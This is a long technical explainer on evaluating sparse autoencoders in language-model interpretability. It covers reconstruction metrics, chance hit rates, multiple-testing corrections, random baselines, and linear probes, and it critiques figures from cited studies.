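The ordinary SAE and the cosine-scored SAE each explained about 77% of the variance. Naihin and Stambler tested how well the best single latent from each could classify texts in eight tasks, such as identifying a language. Average accuracy was 66.7% for the ordinary SAE and 81.3% for the cosine-scored one. Of the ordinary SAE's latents, 55,789 had no counterpart in the other dictionary, and 86% of their activations fell on the quarter of tokens with the largest norms. When both SAEs could use only the latents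 they shared, the gap shrank to 2 percentage points. A search of the ordinary dictionary could therefore miss a concept that the same search would find in another dictionary with the same reconstruction score.

On the same quarter of tokens, the ordinary SAE's reconstructions were 9.5 times as long as the inputs, and its variance explained was −184 (predicting the average would score 0). This is hard to reconcile with an overall score of 0.77. If 9.5 is typical of those tokens, their squared error is at least 8.5², or about 72, times the squared length of their inputs. They make up a quarter of the sample and have the longest inputs, so the overall FVU should be at least 18. Naihin and Stambler point out that variance within the quarter is small compared with the overall variance, but this can't explain such a large gap. The two scores were probably calculated on different tokens or with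 different formulas.

The advantage of cosine scoring was only 3.4 points on Gemma 2 2B, and it disappeared at deep layers of three models with an older form of normalisation. The ordinary SAE was also better at classifying sentiment. A language model rated about 20% of latents in each dictionary as interpretable, so some of the unmatched latents may track things that the eight tasks don't test. Norm also matters to the model because each block adds its update to the unnormalised vector, and the same update turns a long vector less than a short one.

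### One bad coordinate in Bird-MAE

An outlier can also ruin training, as in OSU NLP Group's *Debugging Bird-MAE Activations*. About 80% of the latents were dead from the start in TopK SAEs trained on activations from Bird-MAE, a transformer for birdsong recordings.

The researcher collected 300,000 activation vectors from layer 14 of Bird-MAE and the same number from DINOv3, an image model whose activations were known to behave well. Each vector had 1,024 coordinates. The researcher plotted a histogram of all 307 million values from each model, with a logarithmic vertical axis. Bird-MAE's histogram had a separate cluster far to the right. Every value in that cluster came from coordinate 296, which ranged from about 2,550 to 4,625, while most other coordinates stayed between −10 and 10. Coordinate 296 jumped to about 2,200 in the model's first feed-forward block, whose output weights for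 it were abnormally large.

The record doesn't include an explanation of why this kills latents, but the cause may be the size of coordinate 296. A random unit vector with 1,024 coordinates has a typical coordinate of about 0.03. Multiplied by 3,000, that adds about 90 to a latent's value, while all the other coordinates together add perhaps 5 or 10. The latents that start with the largest weights on coordinate 296 therefore take the top k places on almost every token, and the rest never fire. Unlike a massive activation on the first token, this outlier is present on every token, so dropping a few tokens would not help.

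The fix was to record activations after the normalisation step that precedes the feed-forward block. According to OSU NLP Group, that step suppresses coordinate 296 because its learned weight for that coordinate is near zero. SAE training then worked normally.

### Whether recording after normalisation changes the subject

An SAE trained after normalisation describes what one feed-forward block reads. The residual stream also carries information that this block does not use but later blocks may, so a zero result from such an SAE supports a narrower conclusion than one from a residual-stream SAE. Their splice losses are not comparable because the original residual stream still bypasses the block when the post-normalisation SAE is spliced in.

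Normalisation can also erase differences between tokens. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that it turns tokens with massive activations into almost identical vectors, even when their other coordinates are very different. This is harmless for most searches, but not for those that use activations from newlines or the first token.

The outlier in coordinate 296 still affects later layers, because normalisation divides by the standard deviation of the coordinates, which the outlier largely determines. OSU NLP Group's explanation that the outlier never reaches later layers is therefore not quite right. With 1,024 coordinates, a single value of 2,550 gives a standard deviation of about 80, and 4,625 gives about 145, so variation in the outlier changes the scale of every other coordinate by a factor of up to 1.8.

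Recording after normalisation is a good choice for studying what the next block reads, but for studying the residual stream, removing the outlier direction before training and adding it back afterwards changes less. Normalising without the model's learned weights is not a safe substitute, because content FVU rose from 0.32 to 0.47 when Delisle and Tan did this to each of Qwen's activation vectors.

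### What to calculate instead

Calculating content FVU requires only the activations and their reconstructions. A researcher can estimate PC1 from about 50,000 activations after subtracting their average, then remove it from both the errors and the activations before calculating FVU. If PC1 accounts for less than 10% of the variance, the correction is at most about 11% and hardly matters. The calculation is also worth repeating without extreme tokens. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* excludes tokens whose squared norm is more than 20 times the median. These tokens accounted for essentially all the reconstruction error at layers 6 to 15 of Qwen3 8B.

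Grouping tokens by norm shows where the error lies. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the 1.9% of tokens with the largest norms had 18 times the average squared error of the other tokens, measured outside PC1, and accounted for about a quarter of the total. In GPT-2, the largest-norm tokens accounted for less than 1%, so excluding them would barely improve the content score. It helps to report each group's squared error and the ratio of the reconstruction's length to the activation's, because an FVU calculated within a group can become very large if the group has little variance.

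Splice loss can distinguish SAEs that explain almost the same share of variance. Qwen 2.5 7B's ordinary loss of 2.51 rose by 0.115 with the standard SAE and by 0.065 with the one trained without PC1, though both explained more than 99.9% of the variance. But splice loss can miss differences too. Naihin and Stambler's two kinds of SAE preserved the model's predictions almost equally well, despite the gap of nearly 15 points in classification. On artificial data, an SAE can also reconstruct its inputs well but recover the true features poorly.

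All these averages are insensitive to rare concepts. Suppose a concept occurs on one token in 10,000 and accounts for a tenth of the content variance on that token. If the SAE misses the concept completely, content FVU rises by 0.1 on the tokens where the concept is present, but by only about 0.00001 on ordinary text.

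## Hit rates that would look the same by chance

Averages over a whole dictionary hide the loss of a rare concept, so researchers usually count how often the concept's latents fire. This count can also mislead. Each token gives every latent another chance to fire, so even five latents unrelated to the concept may produce a hit in nearly every text.

### The chance of at least one hit

Suppose a researcher picks n latents, each with density p, and counts a text of T tokens as a hit if any of them fires on any token. If all firings are independent, the chance of a hit is

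1 − (1 − p)^(nT)

The Gemma Scope support thread gives realistic values. On a typical token of its 83-token prompt, 105 of the 16,384 latents were active, an average density of 0.0064. Even if the code is healthy, five latents of that density have a 93% chance of at least one hit over the whole prompt. On the first token, 5,245 latents were active, a density of 0.32, so five latents have an 85% chance of at least one hit on that token alone.

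| Density of each of five latents | 1 token | 83 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.05% | 4% | 39% |
| 0.0064 | 3% | 93% | over 99.9% |
| 0.32 | 85% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The first row is about the density of an average latent in the million-latent dictionary that Tian and colleagues studied.

The start token's vector is the same in every text, so the same latents fire on it each time. If the harness counts that token, about 85% of possible sets of five latents have a hit rate of exactly 100%, whatever the texts are about.

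The formula usually overestimates the chance hit rate on ordinary tokens. Latents often fire on several neighbouring tokens in a row, which leaves fewer separate chances of a hit. If each firing lasts five tokens, the chance of a hit falls from 93% to about 41%. Densities also vary widely within a dictionary. Suppose 1% of the latents have a density of 0.32 and the rest share a lower density that keeps the average at 0.0064. Five latents drawn at random then have a 75% chance of a hit over 83 tokens. The formula can show that a hit rate might be uninformative, but measuring the actual chance rate requires running the same latents on unrelated text.

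Text length can also create a difference in hit rate between two groups of texts. Five latents that each have a density of 0.001 and no connection to deception produce a hit in 63% of 200-token transcripts that contain deception and in 22% of 50-token honest answers. The rate is nearly three times as high for the deceptive transcripts only because they are longer.

### What to report instead

A hit rate should be reported with its base rate, which is the hit rate on texts where the concept is absent. The lift is the hit rate divided by the base rate. A lift of 1 means that the latents fire equally often with and without the concept. If the base rate is 93%, the lift can't exceed 1.08 even if the latents fire on every text that contains the concept, so the hit rate can provide almost no evidence that they respond to the concept.

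The usual remedy is to stop asking whether a latent fired and ask how strongly. Suppose a latent fires on all of eight texts, four with the concept and four without. Its hit rate is 100% in both groups and its lift is 1. These are its highest activations:

| Texts | Highest activation in each text |
|---|---|
| With the concept | 9, 7, 6, 3 |
| Without the concept | 4, 2, 2, 1 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen text with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen text without it, counting ties as half. Here the text with the concept scores higher in 15 of the 16 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.94. A useless latent would score about 0.5, so this one separates the two groups of texts well, even though its hit rate was uninformative.

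For this comparison to be reliable, the texts without the concept should match the texts with it in length, topic, format and source, and ideally differ only in the concept. Length affects activation strength as well as hits, since the highest of 200 activations tends to be larger than the highest of 50.

A second comparison is between the chosen latents and many random sets of latents with the same densities. The researcher calculates the lift or AUROC for each set and checks how the chosen set ranks. If a third of the random sets do better, the chosen latents' score is little evidence that their labels are informative.

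Accuracy can be as uninformative as a hit rate when one answer is very common. In a self-published 2026 pilot project, researchers predicted facts such as a person's native language from the activations of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, and accepted a prediction only if a separate database supported it in two independent ways. All 55 accepted predictions about native language were correct. The researchers then replaced the predictor with one that answered "French" for everybody. The same database check accepted 63 of these answers, of which 88.9% were correct.

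### When a search found the latents

So far, the researcher has chosen the latents before looking at the results, but people often score every latent in the dictionary and keep the best. Testing 65,536 useless latents at the 5% level gives about 3,277 false positives (65,536 × 0.05). The real number may be lower because many latents fire on none of the texts and so cannot pass the test, but it will still be far too large to inspect by hand.

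The highest-scoring latent in a large set can look convincing even if every latent is useless. If the scores of 65,536 useless latents follow a normal distribution, the highest is usually more than four standard deviations above the average. A single latent chosen in advance would score that high by chance about once in 30,000 attempts.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) demonstrates the problem on a language model with random weights. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found brain regions that seemed to respond. The 2025 test ran 300 film-review sentences through an untrained copy of BERT, an early Google language model, and checked many directions at each layer for a correlation with positive or negative sentiment. Several correlations were statistically significant at the 5% level, although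 the model had learned nothing.

The simplest correction is Bonferroni's, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 65,536 latents, each needs a p-value of at most 0.05/65,536, or about 0.00000076. This makes false positives rare, but with too few texts it also rules out true ones. Twenty texts can be divided into two groups of ten in 184,756 ways, so even a latent that separates the groups perfectly has a p-value of 1/184,756 in a rank test, about seven times too large. A search with ten texts per group will therefore find nothing, whether or not any latent separates the groups. A latent can pass only with at least twelve texts per group.

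A permutation test is less strict when many latents behave alike. It has three steps:

1. Shuffle the labels among the texts, so that any connection with the concept is accidental.
2. Repeat the whole search on the shuffled labels, including the choice of layer, latent and threshold, and record the best score.
3. Do this B times, and count how many of the shuffled searches did at least as well as the real one.

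The p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1), where B is the number of times the labels are shuffled and k is the number of shuffles that give a hit rate at least as high as the real labels do. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), and as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out, 20 shuffles are enough to get below 0.05. Labels must be shuffled between whole texts, not tokens, because tokens from the same text are not independent. If the texts come in matched pairs, the shuffle should swap labels only within each pair.

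People skip the second step. If they shuffle the labels for the winning latent alone, they compare the best of 65,536 latents with a typical useless one, and the winner nearly always passes the test.

The researchers who tried "French" made a similar mistake with an SAE of 24,576 latents. They looked for latents that identified categories such as "human", and 41 reached the required precision of 90% on new text. But 23 random directions also did, partly because 63% of the examples were humans. In a stricter test, a latent had to beat the best of 24,576 random directions, and none of the 41 passed. That test also removed a direction that all the examples shared and required a clear margin over rival categories, so the comparison with the best random direction may not have been the only reason they failed. Each latent also had only about eight usable activations, so even a good one was unlikely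 to pass.

The easiest way to avoid this is to search for latents on one set of texts and test them on another. If the search leaves five latents, the Bonferroni threshold on the new texts is 0.05/5 = 0.01.

### Controlling false discoveries with knockoffs

The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false positive. A researcher who expects many latents to be relevant may accept a few mistakes to get a longer list. They can instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of mistakes among the selected latents. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, proposed doing this for SAEs with knockoffs, a statistical method.

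A knockoff is an artificial copy of a latent. It has the same correlations with the other latents as the original does, but adds no information about the label. The researcher fits one model that predicts the label from all the latents and all the knockoffs, then calculates

W = |weight of the latent| − |weight of its knockoff|

A useless latent is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of latents with W below −t therefore estimates how many useless ones have W above t. The method picks the smallest t for which

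(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

where q is the chosen false discovery rate.

Enkhbayar applied this method to an SAE with 32,768 latents for layer 3 of Pythia 70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews. It selected 129 of the 512 most active latents at a q of 10%. The formula implies that at most 11 latents scored below their knockoffs by the same margin.

The 10% is an average over many repetitions of the experiment, so this particular list could contain a higher share of mistakes. The figure also holds only if the knockoffs closely imitate the latents. Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution, which poorly matches activations that are zero on most inputs. The highest-ranked latent fired on 74% of the inputs, and the rarer latents that might detect sentiment more specifically were mostly outside the 512. Failing to select a latent doesn't show that it is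 useless, so the results don't establish Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% of the latents carry no relevant signal.

The numerator is never less than 1, so with q at 10%, the fraction cannot fall to 0.1 unless at least ten latents have W above t. If only three latents represent a concept, the method will usually select none of them, however good they are, so a zero result does not show that no latents represent the concept.

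Even a corrected hit rate doesn't show whether the model uses the latent. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, show that a score based only on how activations vary with a behaviour cannot, in general, determine the effect of changing the latent. In one of their examples, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the latent with the strongest association barely changed this probability, but removing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

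They also predicted the effect of removing single latents in four combinations of model and SAE. Predictions from a linear model of the association had the right sign in 17% to 35% of cases, below the 50% expected from guessing. Multiplying the change in the activation by the gradient of the model's output gave the right sign in 91% to 97%. Computing the gradient takes only one backward pass per prompt, so this is a quick next test for a latent that has passed a search-wide permutation test.

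### SAEs trained on random transformers

Correcting for the search removes coincidences, but leaves real patterns that come from the text rather than from anything the model learned. In the untrained BERT, a simple classifier could also predict sentiment better than chance from a whole layer's activations. A random network still turns different words into different vectors, so the classifier can use words such as "terrible" that indicate sentiment.

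To measure this effect on SAEs, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on several versions of the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters:

- the ordinary trained model
- the model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size
- the same, but with the trained word vectors left in place
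- the model as it was before training began
- a control in which every token received a new random vector each time it appeared

A language model wrote a description of each of 100 latents from each SAE. A language model then used each description to judge whether the marked tokens in a text were ones where the latent fired. In Pythia 6.9B, the scores for the trained and random models overlapped, while the control scored near chance. In smaller models, the random versions scored lower than the trained version.

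The control shows that the scores can come from latents for individual words. Even in a random transformer, a word has the same starting vector each time, so an SAE can learn such latents. One latent from the untrained Pythia 6.9B fired on "trainers" in texts about tennis coaches, medical simulators and running shoes. Its behaviour is easy to describe correctly, even though the model has not learned what any of these things are.

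A hit from such a latent shows that a word was in the text. If a search for deception finds a latent for the word "lie", the same kind of latent will fire on stories about liars in an untrained model too. Repeating the search on an untrained model would reveal this, but it requires training another SAE. Heap and colleagues' experiments, with SAEs at every fourth layer, took about 70 hours on one GPU for each version of Pythia 6.9B. A keyword search is a faster substitute. If it separates the texts as well as the latents do, the latents have shown nothing about the model beyond its input.

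Heap and colleagues were able to distinguish the trained model from the random ones by measuring how widely each latent's activations were spread over different tokens. The spread stayed low in the random models but grew from layer to layer in the trained model, as it should if later latents respond to meaning instead of single words. Only the trained model had latents that fired on many different tokens and also matched their descriptions.

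### SAEs with frozen random parts

Random transformers test whether the model's training mattered. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and tested whether the dictionary's training mattered. They trained ordinary SAEs alongside three handicapped kinds:

- Frozen decoder: the latents' directions are random and never change, while the encoder learns which to use.
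- Frozen encoder: the weights that determine when each latent fires are random, while the thresholds and the decoder learn.
- Soft-frozen decoder: the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three training runs:

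| SAE | Variance explained | Accuracy of best single latent | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 72.1% | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 78.5% | 65.9% | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 57.0% | 69.2% | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 47.5% | 63.8% | 0.641 |

The third column shows the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the most relevant latent to identify something such as a text's language or topic. Guessing gives 50%, which the trained SAE beats by 22 points and random directions beat by 19. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that this is another effect of searching, since some of 73,728 latents will correlate with almost any concept.

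The last column measures whether a researcher can change one fact without changing others. For example, copying latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" should make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The score averages success at changing the first fact and success at preserving the rest.

Descriptions of the latents were no more useful for distinguishing the SAEs. From a description, a language model could predict when a latent fired with 90% accuracy for the fully trained SAE and 88% for the soft-frozen one.

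Korznikov and colleagues overstate these results when they say the baselines match trained SAEs. Their abstract uses the frozen decoder for the classification comparison and the soft-frozen decoder for editing, but neither baseline did well on both. Across all their comparisons between a baseline and a fully trained SAE, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 for variance explained, 21 of 30 for classification and 20 of 30 for editing. Some of the other differences may be real but too small to detect with three runs of each.

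The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds, because its latents can learn a great deal about features while staying within the similarity limit. Suppose a latent starts in a random direction r, at right angles to a true feature f. It may move to 0.8r + 0.6f, which has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its start, the lowest allowed, and 0.6 with the feature. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Raising the limit to 0.95 still leaves room for a similarity of 0.31 with the feature. With that change, the editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681 and the classification accuracy from 65.9% to 63.7%.

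### Reconstruction without recovery

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions. An average of 20 features were active at a time, and a few were common while most were rare. The SAEs had matching settings, with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, and BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs (which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones) recovered only 7% to 9%.

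The recovered features were almost all among the most common. Given the range of frequencies in the experiment, the most common 7% of features account for about 50% of all activations, and the most common 9% for about 59%. An SAE can therefore explain much of the variance by recovering a small fraction of the features. This is less alarming than the headline figure suggests for someone studying common features, but worse for someone searching for a rare concept, since almost all the missing features were rare.

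Rarity wasn't the only cause. When every feature was equally common, BatchTopK recovered only 3 out of 3,200, yet it still explained about 67% of the variance. TopK recovered 99.9% of them, which shows that the data contained enough information to find the features. TopK's success did not carry over to Gemma's activations, where its frozen versions were also close to the trained one.

### "Reasoning" latents and cue words

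A latent can pass a comparison with random dictionaries and still detect something other than its label. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested latents of the kind that earlier researchers had linked to reasoning. They took 1,000 texts with step-by-step reasoning and 1,000 ordinary web texts, cut each to 64 tokens, and recorded each latent's highest activation in each text. They ranked the latents by Cohen's d, the difference between the average highest activations in the two sets divided by the standard deviation, and kept the top 100. These latents had an average d between 0.68 and 1.04, usually considered a medium to large difference.

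Reasoning texts also contain characteristic words, such as "wait" and "therefore". For each latent, Ma and colleagues found the tokens that activated it most strongly and inserted a few of them into the ordinary texts. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, 45% to 90% of the latents responded, counting effects as small as d = 0.2. In the main experiments, 23% to 66% showed a large effect, with a d of at least 0.8.

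Ma and colleagues tried several ways of inserting the tokens and classified each latent by its strongest result, which can also inflate these figures. With six independent attempts at the 5% level, a latent that didn't respond would have up to a 26% chance of passing at least once. The true chance is lower because the attempts used the same texts and similar tokens, and the problem mainly affects latents with small effects.

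They took up to 20 of the remaining latents from each experiment, 248 in all, and had Gemini 3 Pro propose what each one detected. Gemini then wrote texts without reasoning that should activate the latent, and rewrote reasoning texts to make the latent stop activating while keeping their meaning. A text without reasoning counted as a success if it produced at least half of the latent's highest activation on the original reasoning texts, and a rewritten text did if it produced less than a twentieth. Gemini had up to ten rounds, and none of the 248 latents qualified as a genuine reasoning latent. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

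Ma and colleagues offer a mechanism by which a sparsity penalty can preserve a cue word but remove the reasoning. Suppose a reasoning text has a component of size 1 along the direction for a cue word, and another of length 1 that represents the reasoning but is spread over 100 directions. Each of those 100 directions then has a typical value of 0.1. If the penalty shrinks every value by 0.3 and sets values smaller than 0.3 to zero, the cue remains at 0.7 and almost all of the reasoning disappears, even though the dictionary contains every direction needed to represent it.

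Under the study's strict definition, a genuine reasoning latent had to stay inactive on typical reasoning phrases in other texts and stay active under any rewriting that preserved the logic. Ma and colleagues say their results don't exclude the possibility that a latent represents reasoning and also responds to its usual vocabulary, or that many latents represent reasoning together. Anyone who repeats the test should also run it on a latent with a well-established meaning, such as the one for Arabic script. If ten rounds of counterexamples can disqualify that latent too, failing the test is only weak evidence that a latent doesn't represent reasoning.

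Ordinary web text is a poor comparison when measuring hit rates for reasoning, because it lacks the vocabulary as well as the reasoning. Better comparison texts would contain words such as "wait" and "therefore" but no argument.

### What a tie with a random baseline shows

The meaning of a tie depends on what the researcher made random.

| Made random | Left as it was | A tie suggests that |
|---|---|---|
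| Labels on the texts | Model and dictionary | The search would have found something as good by luck |
| Choice of latents, at the same density | Model, dictionary and texts | The chosen latents are no more informative than others |
| Weights of the model | Texts and SAE training | The score reflects the text or the architecture |
| Part of the SAE | Model and texts | The score does not require that part to be learned |

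In each case, the direct conclusion is about the score, because two things can tie when they are equally good or when the score can't separate them. Korznikov and colleagues' editing scores for layer 16 of Llama 3 8B clearly show that a score can fail to separate them. One frozen SAE had failed completely, explaining 0% of the variance and scoring exactly 50% on classifying texts, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, against 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. Half of the editing score rewards leaving other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing gets about 0.5. A tie on that layer would therefore give almost no information about any SAE.

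A tie therefore removes a reason to trust the dictionary, but it is not a reason to reject it. Korznikov and colleagues call their work a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs. Heap and colleagues likewise do not claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models, and when they measured how widely activations spread over tokens, they found a difference that did not show up in the description scores. When a score ties with its baseline, the next step is to find a score that is better for a dictionary known to be good than for one known to be bad.

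Concept latents and unrelated latents can also tie at zero. For five unrelated latents with a density of 0.0001, there is a 96% chance that none of them will fire over 83 tokens. If the five latents for a concept don't fire on a short prompt either, almost any other five latents in the dictionary would give the same result. The zero is informative only if the concept's latents do fire on texts of the same length that clearly contain the concept.

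## Zero hits: finding where the concept was lost

Suppose the harness passes its tests but the chosen latents never fire, even on texts that clearly contain the concept. Either the model does not represent the concept at that layer, or the information disappears between the activations and the chosen latents. A researcher can usually tell which by training simple classifiers at three points along that path.

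### Three probes

A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each coordinate of a vector by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers train it on texts labelled for the concept, then test it on labelled texts left out of training. The held-out texts are essential because a probe with more coordinates than training texts can nearly always separate the training texts perfectly, whatever their labels.

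The first probe takes the raw activation x, the second takes the SAE's reconstruction x̂, and the third takes the code z. All three should use the same texts and token positions. With dᵢ as latent i's direction and b as the decoder bias, a probe with weights w computes

w·x̂ = w·b + Σ zᵢ(w·dᵢ)

Any probe that works on the reconstruction therefore has an equivalent on the full code, which gives latent i the weight w·dᵢ, so the third probe should use only a few latents. A k-sparse probe uses the k most informative ones, and the researcher increases k from 1 until the probe succeeds.

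| Raw activations | Reconstruction | A few latents | Most likely explanation of the zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | Fails | The concept is absent at this layer and position, or its form is not linear |
| Succeeds | Fails | Fails | The SAE left the concept in its reconstruction error |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | The concept is spread over many latents |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | The researcher chose the wrong latents |

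In the toy example from the first section, the concept was a large second coordinate, and choosing latent 2, which never fired, produced the zero. All three probes would succeed there. The second coordinate still separates tokens A and D (3.6) from the others (0) in the reconstructions, and latent 4 fires only on A and D.

Each latent contributes zᵢ(w·dᵢ) to the probe's total, so the equation also shows which latents carry the concept on a given token. On token A, with w = (0, 1, 0), latent 4 contributes 3.6, latent 3 contributes nothing, and the remaining 0.4 of the original 4 is in the reconstruction error. In a real dictionary, some latents contribute on every text, so it helps to subtract each latent's average contribution on texts without the concept. One large contribution then suggests that a latent with an unexpected label carries the concept, while many small ones suggest that the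 concept is split across several latents.

### Google DeepMind's search for harmful intent

Smith and colleagues trained probes at all three points to find out whether SAEs help detect harmful requests. They used layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The harmful training prompts came from the public dataset HarmBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, also public. To make the task harder, they wrapped some harmful prompts in jailbreaks, texts designed to get round a model's refusals. They also made some harmful-looking prompts innocent, for example by asking only how many words the text contained.

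A second test set used other sources, two jailbreaks that were not in the training data and two new ways of making a prompt innocent. In all there were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples from the same sources, and 3,850 examples in the second set. These are the AUROC scores for the raw activations, and how much lower the scores were for the reconstructions:

| Input to the probe | Training texts | New texts, same sources | New sources and jailbreaks |
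|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Reconstruction, original SAE | 0.0009 lower | 0.0018 lower | 0.048 lower |
| Reconstruction, SAE fine-tuned on chats | 0.0013 lower | 0.0024 lower | 0.039 lower |

The model's activations clearly contain the information. On texts from the same sources, the reconstructions seem to preserve it almost perfectly too, so testing only on those texts would have suggested that the SAE kept everything. The loss appears only with new sources and jailbreaks, where the probe on the original SAE's reconstructions ranks a harmless prompt above a harmful one in about one pair in 20, compared with one in 1,000 for the raw activations.

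No single latent could fit even the training texts. Probes on roughly 5 to 20 latents came close to the raw probe on familiar text but did clearly worse on the second test set. A search for one harmful-intent latent would therefore have found little, even though the model's activations separate harmful from harmless prompts almost without error.

Some of this loss came from the SAEs' training text. The original SAEs were trained on the chat model's activations on web text formatted as user prompts, but not on real conversations. Fine-tuning on conversations closed about half the gap between the latent probes and the raw probe, though it reduced the reconstruction gap by only a fifth. Training from scratch on conversations worked no better, and adding the study's own harmful prompts to the fine-tuning data made no significant difference.

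Smith and colleagues suggest several reasons for the remaining gap. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would have no short list of latents for it. The SAE may also lack some relevant directions, or represent misleading cues as clearly as the real ones. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

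The same result appears for concepts other than harmful intent. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes on raw activations with probes on SAE latents (SAE probes) for 113 classification tasks. When they used validation data to choose the best probe for each task, they chose an SAE probe for 14 tasks, and average performance was slightly worse than when they excluded SAE probes. SAE probes also often did worse than raw-activation probes when the test texts differed in style or language from the training texts.

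### Information that the model may not use

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information that predicts the label, but the model may not use that information. In an early version of the harmful-intent data, only the harmless prompts included questions, so a latent for question marks separated the two groups well. A probe on the raw activations could have used the same cue and scored highly without detecting intent. Smith and colleagues found the problem by inspecting latents and corrected the data before the comparison above.

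To test whether the model uses the information a probe finds, a researcher can remove the probe's direction from the activations, with the same controls as for a dense latent, and see whether the model's behaviour changes. A change in the expected behaviour is good evidence of use, but no change is weaker evidence against it, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

If the model represents the information but does not use it, the zero may still be a fault in the dictionary, because SAE training optimises for reconstructing activations whether or not the model uses them. But the missing information does not affect the model's behaviour on these texts.

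### Whether a larger dictionary would help

Searching a larger dictionary sometimes finds a missing concept, but Kantamneni and colleagues found that the number of latents made little difference to their probes, while a higher L0 improved them.

Larger dictionaries can also have less reliable latents. Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity, the share of similar generated texts on which a latent fires again, was 0.92 to 0.94 in Gemma Scope dictionaries with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. To check that the generated texts were similar, they showed reviewers 62 on which a latent had failed to fire. The reviewers judged 79% of these indistinguishable from the latent's own examples, compared with 83% for other real examples. So a larger dictionary is more likely to have a latent for a rare concept, but that latent may miss more of the concept's occurrences.

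Comparing reconstruction probes is a better guide to the cause than size alone. If a larger SAE for the same layer closes the gap between probes on the reconstructions and probes on the raw activations, the first SAE was probably too small. If fine-tuning the SAE on text like the study's closes the gap, the problem was the original training text.

### One concept split over several latents

*Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a dictionary with separate latents for commas and question marks but none for punctuation in general. Researchers call this feature splitting. It produces a false zero when a researcher finds one of the latents and tests it on texts that activate another.

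Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a simple split in a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B. One latent fired on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens starting with a capital "L". To detect such splits, they increased k, the number of latents a k-sparse probe uses, and tracked the probe's F1 score, which combines the share of hits that are correct with the share of cases found. If adding a latent raised F1 by more than 0.03, they counted that latent as part of the split. In clear cases, F1 rose by 0.05 to 0.1.

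Once a researcher knows the parts, they can solve the problem by counting a hit when any part fires, although this raises the base rate and becomes less practical as the number of parts grows. Kantamneni and colleagues compared one latent with eight on tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts. For recognising the phrase "living room", one latent about living rooms generalised better than eight. For recognising politicians among historical figures, they concluded that all eight were necessary. They wrote that using fewer increased performance, but their conclusion makes sense only if performance decreased.

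### Absorption

In the first section's example of absorption, a latent for "short" fires in place of the one for words starting with S. Chanin and colleagues found this at layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B.

This arrangement lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose "starts with S" has the direction (1, 0) and "short" has the direction (0, 1), so the token "short" has the activation (1, 1). Two latents along those directions reconstruct it exactly, with an activation of 1 each. One latent along (0.71, 0.71) also reconstructs it exactly, with an activation of 1.41. Using the single latent reduces L0 from 2 to 1 and the sum of activations from 2 to 1.41, so the penalty is lower whichever of the two it is based on. The general "starts with S" latent is still useful for other words, but it has to be inactive on "short".

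Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four artificial features at right angles to one another. The SAE learned all four correctly when they occurred independently. But when the second feature occurred only with the first, the latent for the first stopped firing whenever the second was present, and the direction of the latent for the second became a mixture of both features' directions.

In Gemma, the "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the general latent's. But the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly as the general latent, so the two added similar amounts along the probe's direction. Removing the "short" latent greatly reduced the model's ability to name the word's first letter, while removing only the part of it outside the probe's direction had no significant effect. These results also show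 that the model was using the information along that direction, which the probe's accuracy alone could not show.

They found absorption in every SAE they tested, more often in wide dictionaries and those with a low L0. SAEs with a low L0 tended to have first-letter latents that were usually right when they fired but missed many cases. Their measure is conservative because it counts only words on which none of the general latents fire and one other latent has by far the largest effect.

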